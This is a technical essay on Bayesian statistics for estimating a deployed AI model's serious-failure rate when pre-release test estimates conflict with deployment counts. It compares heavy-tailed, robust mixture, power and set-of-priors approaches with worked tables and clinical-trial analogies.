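O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of such results in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They criticize the usual compromise because it can conflict with both sources it combines, as the gamma update did after 11 detections. With heavy tails, the less favoured source loses some or all of its influence as the conflict becomes more extreme.

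The analyst decides in advance which source will yield in a conflict. Gagnon assumes the data can be trusted and therefore puts the heavy tails on the prior. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) does the reverse, combining heavy-tailed measurement errors with a light-tailed prior on the regression coefficients to limit the influence of outlying observations. A developer could make the second choice by accident if it allowed for highly erratic counts but kept a narrow gamma prior. Its model would then treat a burst of real failures as noise.

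In the running example, the likelihood of the counts falls like e^(−3λ) at high rates and the gamma prior falls like e^(−4λ), ignoring powers of λ. Because both tails are exponential, the coefficients 4 and 3 set the weights in the updated average, which are 4/7 for the prior and 3/7 for the counts however far apart the two are. A prior that falls more slowly than any exponential eventually loses its influence as the conflict grows.

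### How tails affect a Poisson rate

One formula covers all these priors. Let π(λ) be the prior density, and let

s(λ) = λ · π′(λ)/π(λ)

This is roughly the percentage change in the density when λ rises by 1%. Integrating by parts gives the updated average for any reasonably smooth prior:

E(λ | x) = [x + 1 + E(s(λ) | x)] / (nd)

For a gamma prior, s(λ) = a − 1 − bλ, which falls without bound as λ grows. Substituting it gives an updated average of (a + x)/(b + nd). The counts have a fixed weight in this average, 3/7 in the running example, so the gap between the updated average and the observed rate grows in proportion to the conflict.

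If the density instead falls like λ^(−c), then s(λ) settles at −c, and for large counts the updated average approaches

(x + 1 − c)/(nd)

The gap from the observed rate x/(nd) then approaches (c − 1)/(nd), however many failures the developer detects.

A lognormal prior, under which log λ is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, falls between these two cases. Here s(λ) = −1 − (log λ − μ)/σ², so the gap is

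[E(log λ | x) − μ] / (σ² · nd)

which grows only with the logarithm of the rate.

The three priors in the table are matched at ordinary rates to make the comparison fair. Each has a median of 0.92 per million, and its middle half spans a factor of about two. The lognormal has σ = 0.52. The density of the polynomial-tailed prior rises in proportion to λ up to the median and falls as λ^(−3) above it, so c = 3.

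| Failures per million sessions, d = 0.3 | Gamma(4, 4) | Lognormal | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the prior | 0.63 to 1.28 | 0.65 to 1.30 | 0.65 to 1.30 |
| Average before deployment | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Probability of a rate above 3.67 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Average after 3 detections (counts alone: 1.00) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average after 11 detections (counts alone: 3.67) | 2.14 | 2.49 | 3.00 |
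| Average after 30 detections (counts alone: 10.00) | 4.86 | 7.44 | 9.33 |

With 3 detections, the choice of prior makes almost no difference. This meets Gagnon's condition that, when there is no conflict, a heavy-tailed prior should lead to much the same conclusions as the light-tailed one it replaces. With 11 detections the averages differ substantially, and with 30 the polynomial-tailed prior gives an average nearly double the gamma prior's. At 300 detections, the counts imply a rate of 100 per million, and the gamma prior would give 43, the lognormal about 94 and the polynomial-tailed prior 99.

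The heavier tail also represents the uncertainty better. After 11 detections, the posterior standard deviation is about 1.0 per million under the polynomial-tailed prior, compared with 0.55 under the gamma. The 95% posterior interval under the polynomial-tailed prior runs from about 1.4 to 5.3 per million, which includes the rate implied by the counts.

This approach does not specify when the developer overturns its estimate. The developer could reasonably do so when the updated average is closer to the rate from the counts than to the original 1 per million. The polynomial-tailed prior meets this criterion at 6 detections, and the lognormal barely meets it at 7. The gamma prior never meets it at this exposure, because its updated average moves only 3/7 of the way from the original estimate to the rate from the counts.

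### Evidence from crime counts

Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa study these tails for many Poisson rates at once in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (2019). They give each rate a gamma prior with its own scale factor, u, and put a separate distribution on u. For a developer, u could be the factor by which deployment differs from testing. A heavy tail on u would then mean the developer takes seriously the chance that its test conversations were badly unrepresentative.

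Their main theorem gives the limiting gap between the updated average and the count. If u has an inverse-gamma distribution with parameter γ, the prior for λ falls like λ^(−1−γ) and the updated average ends up γ below the count (with nd set to 1). To remove the gap, Hamura and colleagues need a heavier tail, which falls like 1/u divided by a power of log u. This tail is almost as heavy as 1/u, which does not define a probability distribution because its total is infinite. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) uses similar tails to resolve conflicts about both the centre and the spread of a distribution.

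In simulations, the inverse-gamma version estimated small rates better, while the heavier one gave more reliable intervals for large counts. The difference hardly mattered when Hamura and colleagues applied both to real data on crimes in the Tokyo area. Both revealed hotspots that the ordinary gamma model had missed because it pulled high counts towards the average. A developer that uses a gamma prior for many kinds of failure could likewise overlook one that occurs unusually often.

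Weber, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, build a prior for a new clinical trial's control group from earlier trials, allowing for differences between them. They note that priors built this way typically have heavy tails, so a serious conflict with the new data essentially removes their influence. In their example, the response rate ranged from 12% to 37% across eight earlier trials. Those trials had more than 500 patients in total, but the prior carried only as much information as 43 patients would. A developer with several past releases could use the same method, treating each release as an earlier trial.

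### The price of heavier tails

A heavy-tailed prior raises a model's estimated risk before deployment. With the polynomial-tailed prior, the expected number of serious failures in 10 million sessions rises from 10 to about 12, and the probability of a rate above 2 per million rises from 4% to 11%. A developer could keep the average rate at 1 per million by lowering the median to 0.75 per million, but would then be claiming that its model is probably safer than its tests suggested.

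One can reply that the extra risk was there all along and the gamma prior left it out. The polynomial-tailed prior assigns a predictive probability to 3 detected failures that is about 6% lower, in relative terms, than the gamma's. It assigns 11 detected failures 2.2 times the gamma's probability, and 30 nearly 59,000 times. The small loss at 3 failures seems worth accepting for the gains at higher counts, unless the developer has strong reasons to rule out a large error.

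Very heavy tails create a worse problem, because the prior has no finite average when c is 2 or less. Cutting the prior off at one failure per session, the highest rate possible in the model, makes the average finite but can leave it heavily dependent on implausible rates. Suppose a prior has the same median and quartiles as the polynomial-tailed one and falls like λ^(−2) beyond the upper quartile. With the cut-off, its average would be about 5 per million, and nearly half of that would come from rates above 1,000 per million, which no developer releasing such a model would seriously expect. Hamura and colleagues offer a variant with a finite average, though its gap at high counts is slightly larger. The developer could also report a median and an upper percentile, which always exist. After deployment begins, the posterior average is finite because the likelihood supplies an exponential tail,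 but it may remain very high while exposure is small.

### Conflicts that go unannounced

When a heavy-tailed prior resolves a conflict with the data, readers cannot tell from the published average that the original estimate failed. After 11 detections, for example, the developer would publish only an average of 3.00 per million. It also takes more detections to contradict this prior. Under the polynomial-tailed prior, 11 or more detections have a probability of 4.2%, compared with 0.7% under Gamma(4, 4), and the 5% threshold rises from 8 detections to 11.

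A developer that only wants to know the current failure rate is better off with the heavy-tailed prior than with a gamma prior and a pass-or-fail test. If it also wants to judge its forecasting method, it still needs the conflict check, which works with a heavy-tailed prior too. Al-Labadi and Evans recommend estimating a quantity by the value for which the data raise belief by the largest factor. After 11 detections, this estimate is 3.67 per million under all three priors, so reporting it beside the updated average would show the disagreement.

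Lindley assessed forecasters by scoring the probabilities they gave to events that were later observed. A developer could publish such scores for each release. They would reveal a poor record over time, but a single low score, like a single low p-value, does not identify what went wrong.

In a comment on Lindley's 2000 paper, John Nelder said that an analyst can be "coherent and wrong". David Cox, who also commented, argued that analysts should not merge inconsistent sources of information, and that something like a significance test therefore seems unavoidable. He acknowledged that a Bayesian can reserve some probability for the unexpected, but replied that the Bayesian must also describe the unexpected possibilities, which may be totally unknown.

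Cox's point applies to deployment counts. A heavy-tailed prior on λ allows for a higher constant rate, but not for a jailbreak that spreads among users in a single week. A developer that attributed the resulting burst of failures to a higher λ would update coherently but draw the wrong conclusion about the following week.

Lindley conceded part of this in 1980. He expected that informal inspection, such as plotting a model's errors, would usually give the first sign that the model was inadequate, and he allowed analysts to revise their views when something they had not considered came up. The remaining disagreement is about whether the inspection needs a formal threshold. With a heavy-tailed prior, there is a strong case that the rate itself doesn't need one, because the alternative is easy to describe in advance. The case is much weaker for the Poisson model, which the developer should still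 test separately.

### Choosing the tail

The tail exponent c is hard to justify from test data. The tests that produced Gamma(4, 4) measured how often the model failed in the sampled conversations, but they provide little information about how wrong estimates from such tests tend to be. Measuring that error requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

Even a good record of past forecasts may be too short to estimate the shape of the tail, because only the large errors help to estimate it. Suppose a developer has 20 past forecasts and later learned the true rate in every case. About five of these rates would lie above the upper quartile of their forecasts. An estimate of c − 1 from five cases has a standard error of about 45%, so if c were 3, the estimate of c could easily be anywhere from 2 to 4. Hamura and colleagues can estimate γ because they analyse many areas together, which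 a developer with a single kind of failure cannot do.

A developer who chooses a prior family can also fix its tail without noticing. Matching the narrow middle of Gamma(4, 4) with the inverse-gamma construction requires γ above 4 and therefore c above 5. The limiting gap is then more than 1.33 per million, even though the prior counts as heavy-tailed.

The conclusion is not very sensitive to c within a reasonable range. With the same median and quartiles and c set to 2, 3 or 4 beyond the upper quartile, the updated average after 11 detections is about 3.3, 3.0 or 2.7 per million. All three are closer to the observed 3.67 than the gamma's 2.14. A developer who uses a gamma prior is also making an assumption about the tail, and an extreme one, because the gamma density falls faster than any power of λ.

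O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs they review do not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use. The results also describe what happens as a conflict becomes extreme, whereas 11 detections where 3 were likely is a more moderate conflict, in which the exact shape of the prior still matters. Weber and colleagues suggest that an analyst can get a faster reaction to conflicting data by adding a separate, weakly informative component to the prior.

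## Mixing the estimate with a wider alternative

Instead of giving its prior a heavier tail, a developer can assign a probability to its tests being irrelevant to deployment. Statisticians developed this approach for clinical trials. A new trial needs a control group, and earlier trials have often recorded how similar patients fared on a placebo. A drug company that uses those records can recruit fewer control patients, but its results will be biased if the earlier patients differed from the new ones. Statisticians call this use of old data "borrowing".

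In 2014 Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed the robust mixture prior, a weighted sum of the prior built from old data and a much wider distribution. Weber and colleagues interpret the weight on the wide component, w, as the prior probability that the old data are not relevant to the new trial. For the developer, the prior becomes

π(λ) = (1 − w) · π_E(λ) + w · π_W(λ)

where π_E is the pre-release estimate, Gamma(4, 4), and π_W is the wide component. In what follows the wide component is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 failures per million sessions, which is the same as Gamma(1, 0.1).

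### How the counts change the weight

If the estimate is relevant, the probability of x detections is the negative binomial probability used earlier, here written m_E(x). If it is irrelevant, the probability comes from the same formula with the wide component in place of the estimate:

m_W(x) = [0.1/(0.1 + nd)] · [nd/(0.1 + nd)]^x

Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability that the estimate is irrelevant:

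w′ = w · m_W(x) / [w · m_W(x) + (1 − w) · m_E(x)]

In terms of odds, the update is a single multiplication:

w′/(1 − w′) = [w/(1 − w)] · [m_W(x)/m_E(x)]

The component that predicted the count better gains weight. The posterior for λ is again a mixture, in which each component has been updated separately. At d = 0.3 its average is

(1 − w′) · (4 + x)/7 + w′ · (1 + x)/3.1

*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) works through a small trial in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Earlier trials suggested that about 26% of placebo patients would respond. The wide component of the prior is a uniform distribution with a weight of 0.25. If four of six placebo patients responded, that result would have a probability of 0.043 under the prior from the earlier trials and 0.143 under the uniform distribution. The weight on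 the uniform distribution would rise to 0.525, and the estimated response rate would be 47%, compared with 31% if the prior used only the earlier trials.

The influence of the old data can therefore vary even when w is fixed. Some analysts also give w its own probability distribution, to express their uncertainty about it. Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that, with a single mixture, this leads to the same conclusions about the rate as fixing w at the average of that distribution. *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024) derives the same result for normally distributed effects.

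### The mixture in the running example

After 11 detections at d = 0.3, m_W is 2.2% and m_E is 0.35%, so the odds that the estimate is irrelevant rise by a factor of 6.5. The same count favoured the sceptic's rate of exactly 4 per million by a factor of 33. The factor is smaller for the wide component because it spreads its probability over rates from near zero to more than 30 per million.

One natural criterion is to reject the estimate when the wide component becomes more probable than the component based on the estimate. The table shows the results for three values of w.

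| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate before deployment, per million | 5.50 | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| w′ after 3 detections, d = 0.3 | 15% | 2% | 0.2% |
| w′ after 11 detections, d = 0.3 | 87% | 42% | 6% |
| Average rate after 11 detections, d = 0.3 | 3.64 | 2.87 | 2.25 |
| First count that overturns the estimate, d = 1 | 23 | 33 | 43 |
| First count that overturns the estimate, d = 0.3 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
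| First count that overturns the estimate, d = 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Chance of overturning at d = 0.3 if the estimate is sound | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Chance of overturning at d = 0.3 if the true rate is 3.67 | 86% | 42% | 9% |

At d = 0.3, an observer who starts undecided comes to favor the wider alternative at the same count as the 5% conflict check. An observer who gave the tests a 90% chance of being relevant needs 12 detections, and one who gave them 99% needs 16. With 11 detections, the 90% observer (w = 0.1) still slightly favors the estimate, but the updated average rises to 2.87 per million, close to the 3.00 from the polynomial-tailed prior. The posterior standard deviation is 1.2 per million, compared with 0.55 under Gamma(4, 4) alone, so a conflict no longer makes the result look more certain. With 30 detections, the average is 10.0 per million for all three weights.

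The mixture also lets the developer show the conflict by publishing w′ next to the updated rate. However, it raises the forecast made before anyone has used the model. With w = 0.1, the expected number of serious failures in 10 million sessions rises from 10 to 19.

### Why a vaguer alternative protects the estimate

An even wider alternative would make the developer's estimate harder to overturn, even if the developer chose it to seem open-minded. Suppose the developer set w at 0.1 and then detects 12 failures. If the wide component has a mean of 10 per million, w′ is 0.56. With a mean of 100 it is 0.16, and with a mean of 1,000 it is 0.02. Across these three means, the count needed to overturn the estimate rises from 12 to 15 to 18.

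The cause is easy to see in the formula. If the wide component has a large mean M, the probability it gives to any moderate count is roughly

m_W(x) ≈ 1/(nd · M)

Every tenfold increase in M spreads the same total probability over ten times as many counts, so each count gets about a tenth as much. The estimate's own prediction, m_E(x), stays at 0.19% for 12 detections. The alternative gives that count a probability of 2.2% with a mean of 10, 0.32% with a mean of 100 and only 0.03% with a mean of 1,000, so the widest of the three predicts the count worse than the estimate does. An exponential alternative gives the observed count the highest probability when its mean equals the observed rate, here 4 per million, and even then w′ is only 0.64.

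This is the Lindley–Bartlett effect, also called Lindley's paradox. It also arises in *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (Consonni and Egidi, 2024), where the analyst looks for a sceptical prior that makes an original finding unconvincing. Usually two prior widths do this, and Consonni and Egidi discard the larger because it represents vagueness rather than scepticism. Readers of a developer's report should be equally suspicious of a very wide alternative, which can look humble but is easy for the estimate to outperform.

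### Choosing the weight and the width

Trial statisticians usually judge a prior by simulating many trials and counting how often a useless drug appears to work (the type I error rate) and how often a useful drug is recognised (the power). Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, simulated a trial of 20 patients that borrowed from 15 earlier ones. They varied the weight, location, width and shape of the wide component, and computed the error rates from a million simulated trials.

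Weru and colleagues found that a moderate bias can do more harm than a somewhat larger one, because the mixture still relies on the conflicting old data when the bias is moderate. A very wide component made this worse by leaving a high weight on those data. The usual remedy is a component that carries as much information as one patient. However, when they used a normally distributed component of this kind, centred on the old data, the type I error rate eventually rose to 100% as the bias grew. A wide component with heavy tails prevented this but led to slightly more errors at moderate bias.

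They also simulated trials with 20 patients in each arm and 15 borrowed controls. When the bias could not exceed a tenth of a standard deviation, borrowing added up to 9.8 percentage points of power over a test with the same maximum error rate. When it could reach half a standard deviation, the gain was 0.8 points or less. Borrowing therefore mainly helps analysts who already have good reason to think the bias is small.

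Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, argue that very wide components are safe if the analyst chooses the weight and the width together. They prove that, for normal data and a very wide component, the updated weight depends on these two choices only through the prior odds on the old data divided by the relative width of the wide component. An analyst who widens the component can therefore keep the updated weight the same by giving the component more prior weight.

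Their test case has 150 treated patients, 50 controls and old data equivalent to 100 more controls. They raised the variance of the wide component from 1 to 64 and its weight from 0.5 to 0.89. Power stayed at 80% when the old data were sound, compared with 60% without borrowing. The maximum type I error rate stayed near 17% for any plausible bias. Under an implausibly large bias, the error rate was 99% with the narrower component and 6% with the widest, close to the 5% target.

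This remedy works poorly for failure rates. A normal distribution can widen around the same average, but a failure rate cannot fall below zero, so widening an exponential distribution also raises its average. If the developer raised the alternative's mean from 10 to 100, it would also have to raise w from 0.1 to 0.43 to get the same w′ after 12 detections. Its average forecast before deployment would then be about 44 failures per million, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for a model whose tests suggested one.

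The location of the wide component needs care for the same reason. An exponential distribution with a mean of 10 puts 90% probability on rates above the developer's 1 per million, so using it assumes that a developer whose tests are irrelevant has probably been too optimistic. A more neutral choice, Gamma(0.5, 0.5), keeps the average at 1 per million. With w = 0.1, it then takes 14 detections, rather than 12, for the wide component to outweigh the developer's estimate.

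Ratta and colleagues make a more useful suggestion about how to set the weight. They ask experts for the result at which they would be evenly split on whether the old data are relevant, and work backwards. For the developer,

w = 1 / [1 + m_W(x*)/m_E(x*)]

where x* is the count at which it would be undecided. A developer that names 10 detections at d = 0.3 has in effect chosen w = 0.22 if the wide component has a mean of 10, and 0.66 if it has a mean of 100. This makes the threshold explicit before release, although the developer should still check whether it believes the w that results.

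Many analysts choose the weight to keep error rates acceptable, a practice that *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* contrasts with the subjective reading, in which the weight represents a belief. Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2026), in *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors*, describe a study meant to support a drug's registration in China. The scientific case favoured a substantial weight on the global trial, but the designers had to cut it to 0.3 to keep the type I error rate at 20%. Zhang and colleagues find the low weight counterintuitive, because it implies that a consistent effect in China was unlikely.

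Both approaches are legitimate, but a developer has to say which it used. If it tunes w to limit false alarms, w′ is only an index for making decisions. The developer can claim that the estimate is 58% likely to be relevant only if w was someone's real degree of belief.

Adding a wide component also reduces the information kept from the old data. In *Comparing Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing and Synthetic Control Methods* (2026), it cut that information from the equivalent of about nine patients to about three. Power and the type I error rate stayed the same to two decimal places, so the loss mattered little in that trial.

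### Discounting the estimate with a power prior

A power prior weakens the old data directly. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, write it as

π(λ) ∝ L(λ)^a₀ · π₀(λ)

where L is the likelihood of the old data, π₀ is a vague initial prior, and a₀ lies between 0 and 1. Setting a₀ to 1 uses the old data in full and setting it to 0 ignores them. In the running example, with π₀ proportional to 1/λ, the estimate becomes Gamma(4a₀, 4a₀). A developer that chose a₀ = 0.5 would count its tests as 2 failures in 2 million sessions, and would report 2.60 per million after 11 detections.

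A fixed a₀ shares the main fault of the original gamma prior. With a₀ = 0.5, the estimate has a weight of 2/5 in the updated average whether the developer detects 3 failures or 300. The normalized power prior gives a₀ its own prior and lets the data revise it. If every value of a₀ is equally likely beforehand, 11 detections lower its average only from 0.50 to 0.41, because a single count contains little information about how far to trust another source. The updated rate is about 2.8 per million. Chen and colleagues warn that if the analyst leaves out the constant that makes the power prior integrate to one for each a₀, a prior on a₀ that was meant to be neutral may be informative.

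The methods are closely related. Zhang and colleagues show that, when there is only one earlier source, the prior Weber and colleagues build from earlier trials is a continuous mixture of power priors. It discounts the earlier data more heavily when the true rates are likely to differ more between sources. A power prior suits a developer that thinks its tests are relevant but less informative than their size suggests, while the robust mixture suits one that fears they may be irrelevant.

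### Letting the data set the weight

Since a choice of w is hard to justify, some statisticians calculate it from the new data. The self-adapting mixture prior starts from a margin, the smallest difference between the old and new rates that would make borrowing inappropriate. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* treats this as a test of whether the difference is smaller than the margin. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses, that it is smaller and that it isn't, then determines w.

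Suppose the developer chooses a margin of 1 failure per million, and so compares a rate of 1 with a rate of 2. Six detections are 3.2 times as probable at 2 per million as at 1, which gives the wide component a starting weight of 0.76. Updating this prior with the same six detections gives the wide component a weight of 0.60, so six detections are enough to overturn the estimate, compared with eight when w was fixed at 0.5. If the estimate is sound, six or more detections would occur 13% of the time, and eight or more 4.5% of the time. A larger margin would reduce the false alarms, but the developer would have to justify that margin instead of w.

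Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, set the weight on the diffuse component equal to the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the observed data and data simulated under the informative prior. In their simulations, this reduced the mean squared error when the prior or the model was wrong. They acknowledge the objection that the method uses the data twice, but reply that it approximates a larger model with an extra level of uncertainty.

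Their other defence draws on Darnieder (2011), who showed that a prior may depend on a summary of the data if the analyst then updates it only with the information that the summary leaves out. But if the summary is sufficient, it leaves out nothing about the parameter, and the "prior" is already the posterior. In the running example, the total count x is sufficient for λ, so a developer that computed w from x and followed Darnieder's correction would have no data left for the update.

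For that reason, Chen and colleagues class the self-adapting mixture as empirical Bayes and exclude it from their comparison, which covers methods in which current outcomes enter only through the likelihood. The developer's w is also no longer a probability that anyone held before release, so w′ does not measure how far the evidence should have changed that person's belief. The developer also cannot check the prior against a prediction made in advance, because the prior does not exist until the count arrives.

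The methods can still be useful despite these objections. Weru and colleagues tried a related shortcut, centring the wide component on the new data, and saw no problematic behaviour in their simulations, although it slightly understated the uncertainty. If the developer fixes the whole rule before release, a regulator can simulate it and measure its false alarm rate. But the methods lose a clear interpretation in exchange for a faster reaction. A mixture with a fixed w already responds to the data, and the developer could also make it react faster by raising w.

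### From clinical trials to deployed models

Trial analysts choose their old data carefully. Weber and colleagues advise comparing the patients, their baseline characteristics and their other medication before borrowing any of it. A developer's test conversations may match deployment much less closely than that old data matches a new trial.

*Qualify-Then-Borrow* (Pan, 2026) examines what happens when analysts leave such differences to the mixture. It compares four analyses in 82 scenarios, using a mixture with a weight of 0.5 on each component. Each scenario had 10,000 simulated trials of 50 treated patients and 25 controls. In one scenario, high-response patients made up 80% of the old controls but half of the target population. With 250 old controls, adjusting for this difference before borrowing cut the bias from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points. With only 25 old controls, the adjustment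 did not help.

A developer can do the same by estimating failure rates separately for, say, coding and ordinary conversation, and weighting each rate by that use's share of deployment. This is impossible for a use that did not exist when the tests ran. No choice of w can make up for the missing estimate, so the developer has only the wide component for that part of deployment.

More testing can make the problem worse, and a large but unrepresentative test is most dangerous when the conflict is moderate. Pan simulated old controls with a response rate of 15% when the true rate was 30%. Increasing their number from 50 to 250 lowered their average weight in the mixture from 0.50 to 0.45 but raised the type I error rate from 6.6% to 10.0%, because the larger data set had more influence whenever it kept its weight in the mixture. The same can happen with failure counts. If the developer had tested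 ten times as much and stated a Gamma(40, 40) prior, then with w = 0.1 and 7 detections it would report 1.25 per million, compared with 1.65 under Gamma(4, 4) and 2.33 from the counts alone.

The hardest difference to handle is that trials usually record whether each patient responded, while most serious failures in the running example go unseen. Pan simulated old data in which 20% of non-responders were recorded as responders. Pooling 250 such records with the new data biased the estimated effect by 12.1 percentage points. Using the mixture reduced the bias to 4.8 points, and leaving out the old data reduced it to 0.6. Pan concludes that analysts should exclude data with a known fault they cannot repair, because whether the old and new outcomes agree doesn't show how they were recorded.

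Exclusion works in that scenario because the new trial's records are sound. A developer may have the opposite problem, with careful test results but incomplete deployment counts. Suppose the true failure rate is 3.67 per million and the monitors catch one failure in ten, but the developer believes they catch three in ten. The developer will detect about four failures. With w = 0.1, the probability that the estimate is irrelevant then falls from 10% to 2%, and the missed failures count as evidence that the model is safe.

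Neuenschwander and colleagues show that uncertainty about w does matter when several mixtures share it. This feature of the trial methods may transfer well, because a developer that forecasts many kinds of failure with one test procedure can expect its errors to be related. If the developer gives a common w a Beta(1, 9) distribution, each estimate starts with a 10% chance of being irrelevant. Learning that one estimate is irrelevant raises the chance for each of the others to 18%. Surprising counts of one kind of failure would then make the developer quicker to doubt its estimates for the other kinds.

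The developer still needs a starting value for w. If this is its first model, it has no past forecasts to base it on, and reasonable people could defend anything from 0.01 to 0.5. Over that range, the updated average after 11 detections runs from 2.25 to 3.64 per million.

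## Reporting a range of answers from a set of priors

A developer that cannot defend a single value of w can report the whole range of updated averages. Robust Bayesian analysis extends this idea to every part of the prior. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst collects the priors that fit the available evidence, updates each one with the same data and reports the range of the results. In *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, Bose calls the conclusion robust if this range is small.

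### The case against a single prior

The developer's tests may support an average of 1 failure per million, but a complete prior also specifies how slowly the probability falls at high failure rates and how closely a test session resembles a real one. The developer has little evidence about either. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that requiring analysts to state a complete distribution makes them add assumptions they cannot justify. These assumptions are harmless when data are plentiful, but they can determine the result when there are few or no failures. The gamma and polynomial-tailed priors, for example, agreed closely at ordinary rates but gave very different averages after 11 detections.

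Reporting a range keeps the disagreement among the candidate priors visible, including to regulators and customers who share only some of the developer's beliefs. A Bayesian could reply that the developer should weight the candidate priors by probability and average them. But this produces another single prior, and the developer has no better evidence for the weights than for choosing a single candidate.

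### Contamination classes

One way to build a set of priors is to start from the developer's estimate and allow for a limited amount of error. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, write this set as

Γ = { (1 − ε)·π₀ + ε·q, for every q in Q }

Here π₀ is the original prior, ε is the probability that it is wrong, and Q contains all the distributions that might replace it. The robust mixture prior is one member of this class, with ε set to w and q set to a single wide component, whereas a robust analyst considers every q in Q.

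If the developer sets ε to 0.1 and allows any q, the updated average after 3 detections at d = 0.3 lies between 0.96 and 1.06 per million, so the choice of q hardly matters. After 11 detections, it lies between 2.04 and 4.10. The second range is wider because q gains influence only if it gives the observed count a higher probability than the estimate does. The highest probability any q can give 3 detections is 22%, compared with 17% under the estimate. For 11 detections, the highest possible probability is 34 times the estimate's.

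The upper end of 4.10 comes from a q that puts all its probability on a rate of about 5.2 per million, which nobody would have proposed in advance. Sivaganesan and Berger therefore studied contaminations with a single peak. If q must peak where the estimate does, at 0.75 per million, the range after 11 detections narrows to about 2.1 to 3.3.

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, also considered using the data to pick one good prior from the class. This would give the developer a single number again, with the same drawbacks as calculating w from the counts.

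### Letting the strength of the prior vary

Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin designed a set of priors specifically to respond to prior-data conflict. In *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (2009), they promise cautious inferences "if, and only if, caution is needed". The analyst states one interval for the prior mean and another for the prior's strength, which is the amount of data the prior is equivalent to. The set contains a prior for every combination of mean and strength within those intervals.

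In the running example, let the prior mean m run from 0.5 to 2 failures per million, and the strength s from 1 to 8 million fully observed sessions. Each pair gives a Gamma(sm, s) prior. The developer's Gamma(4, 4) is the member with m = 1 and s = 4. At d = 0.3 and 10 million sessions, the updated average for each pair is

(s·m + x)/(s + 3)

The table gives the lowest and highest averages in the set, first with the strength free to vary and then with it fixed at 4.

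| Detections | Rate from the counts alone | Range, strength 1 to 8 | Width | Range, strength 4 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.13 to 1.45 | 1.33 | 0.29 to 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.73 | 1.09 | 0.71 to 1.57 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.91 to 2.00 | 1.09 | 1.14 to 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 3.67 | 1.36 to 3.25 | 1.89 | 1.86 to 2.71 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 1.45 to 3.50 | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.86 | 0.86 |
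| 30 | 10.00 | 3.09 to 8.00 | 4.91 | 4.57 to 5.43 | 0.86 |

The range is almost twice as wide after 12 detections as after 3 if prior strength varies across the set, but if prior strength is fixed, the width does not change with the number of detections and so does not reveal the conflict.

With a fixed strength, every prior in the set gives the counts the same weight, 3/7, so an extra detection raises all the averages by 1/7 per million. The distance between the highest and lowest averages is 4/7 of the original 1.5, or 0.86, whatever the counts are. A set of priors can therefore hide a conflict just as a single gamma prior does.

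When the priors vary in strength, the counts also move their estimates by different amounts. With the weakest priors, the estimate moves three quarters of the way from the prior mean to the observed rate, and with the strongest it moves only 3/11 of the way. This difference has little effect if the observed rate is close to the prior means. If the observed rate is well above them, the estimates from the weak priors move much further than those from the strong ones, and the range widens. Above 6 detections, each additional detection adds 0.16 per million to the width of the range.

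Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, give an example from equipment testing. An engineer expects 75% of a type of component to survive to a certain age and treats this belief as worth 8 observations. With this single prior, the posterior has the same spread whether 12 of 16 tested components survive or none do. They then let the prior mean range from 70% to 80% and its weight from 1 to 8 observations. Their formulas give a posterior mean between 73% and 77% with 12 survivors, and between 4% and 27% with none.

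*Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) extends such ranges from components to whole systems. It uses a survival signature, which gives the probability that a system works when a given number of each type of component works. In most practical systems, an extra working component never makes the system less reliable, so the lowest prior means give the lowest reliability. The analyst can therefore skip most of the search through possible combinations and see whether a conflict about one component matters to the system. The paper applies the method to component lifetimes, including a case where parts fail surprisingly late. Conflict widens the range in that case too, as zero detections do in the table.

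Walter and colleagues define conflict as an observed rate outside the interval of prior means, which in the running example means fewer than 2 or more than 6 detections. If the developer's Gamma(4, 4) estimate were sound, counts in that range would still occur 37% of the time, because small counts vary widely by chance. The definition explains when the range of answers starts to widen, but it would give too many false alarms to be a good warning that the estimate is wrong.

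The developer also should not present the range as a 95% interval. The range shows how much the average varies from prior to prior, not the uncertainty within each prior. After 11 detections, the 95% intervals for all the priors in the set, taken together, run from 0.76 to 5.24 per million.

### Committing to a single statement

Software engineers who assess nuclear protection systems have gone further and given up gamma priors. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits only to a statement that evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 1 per million". Infinitely many priors satisfy this statement, and the assessor reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

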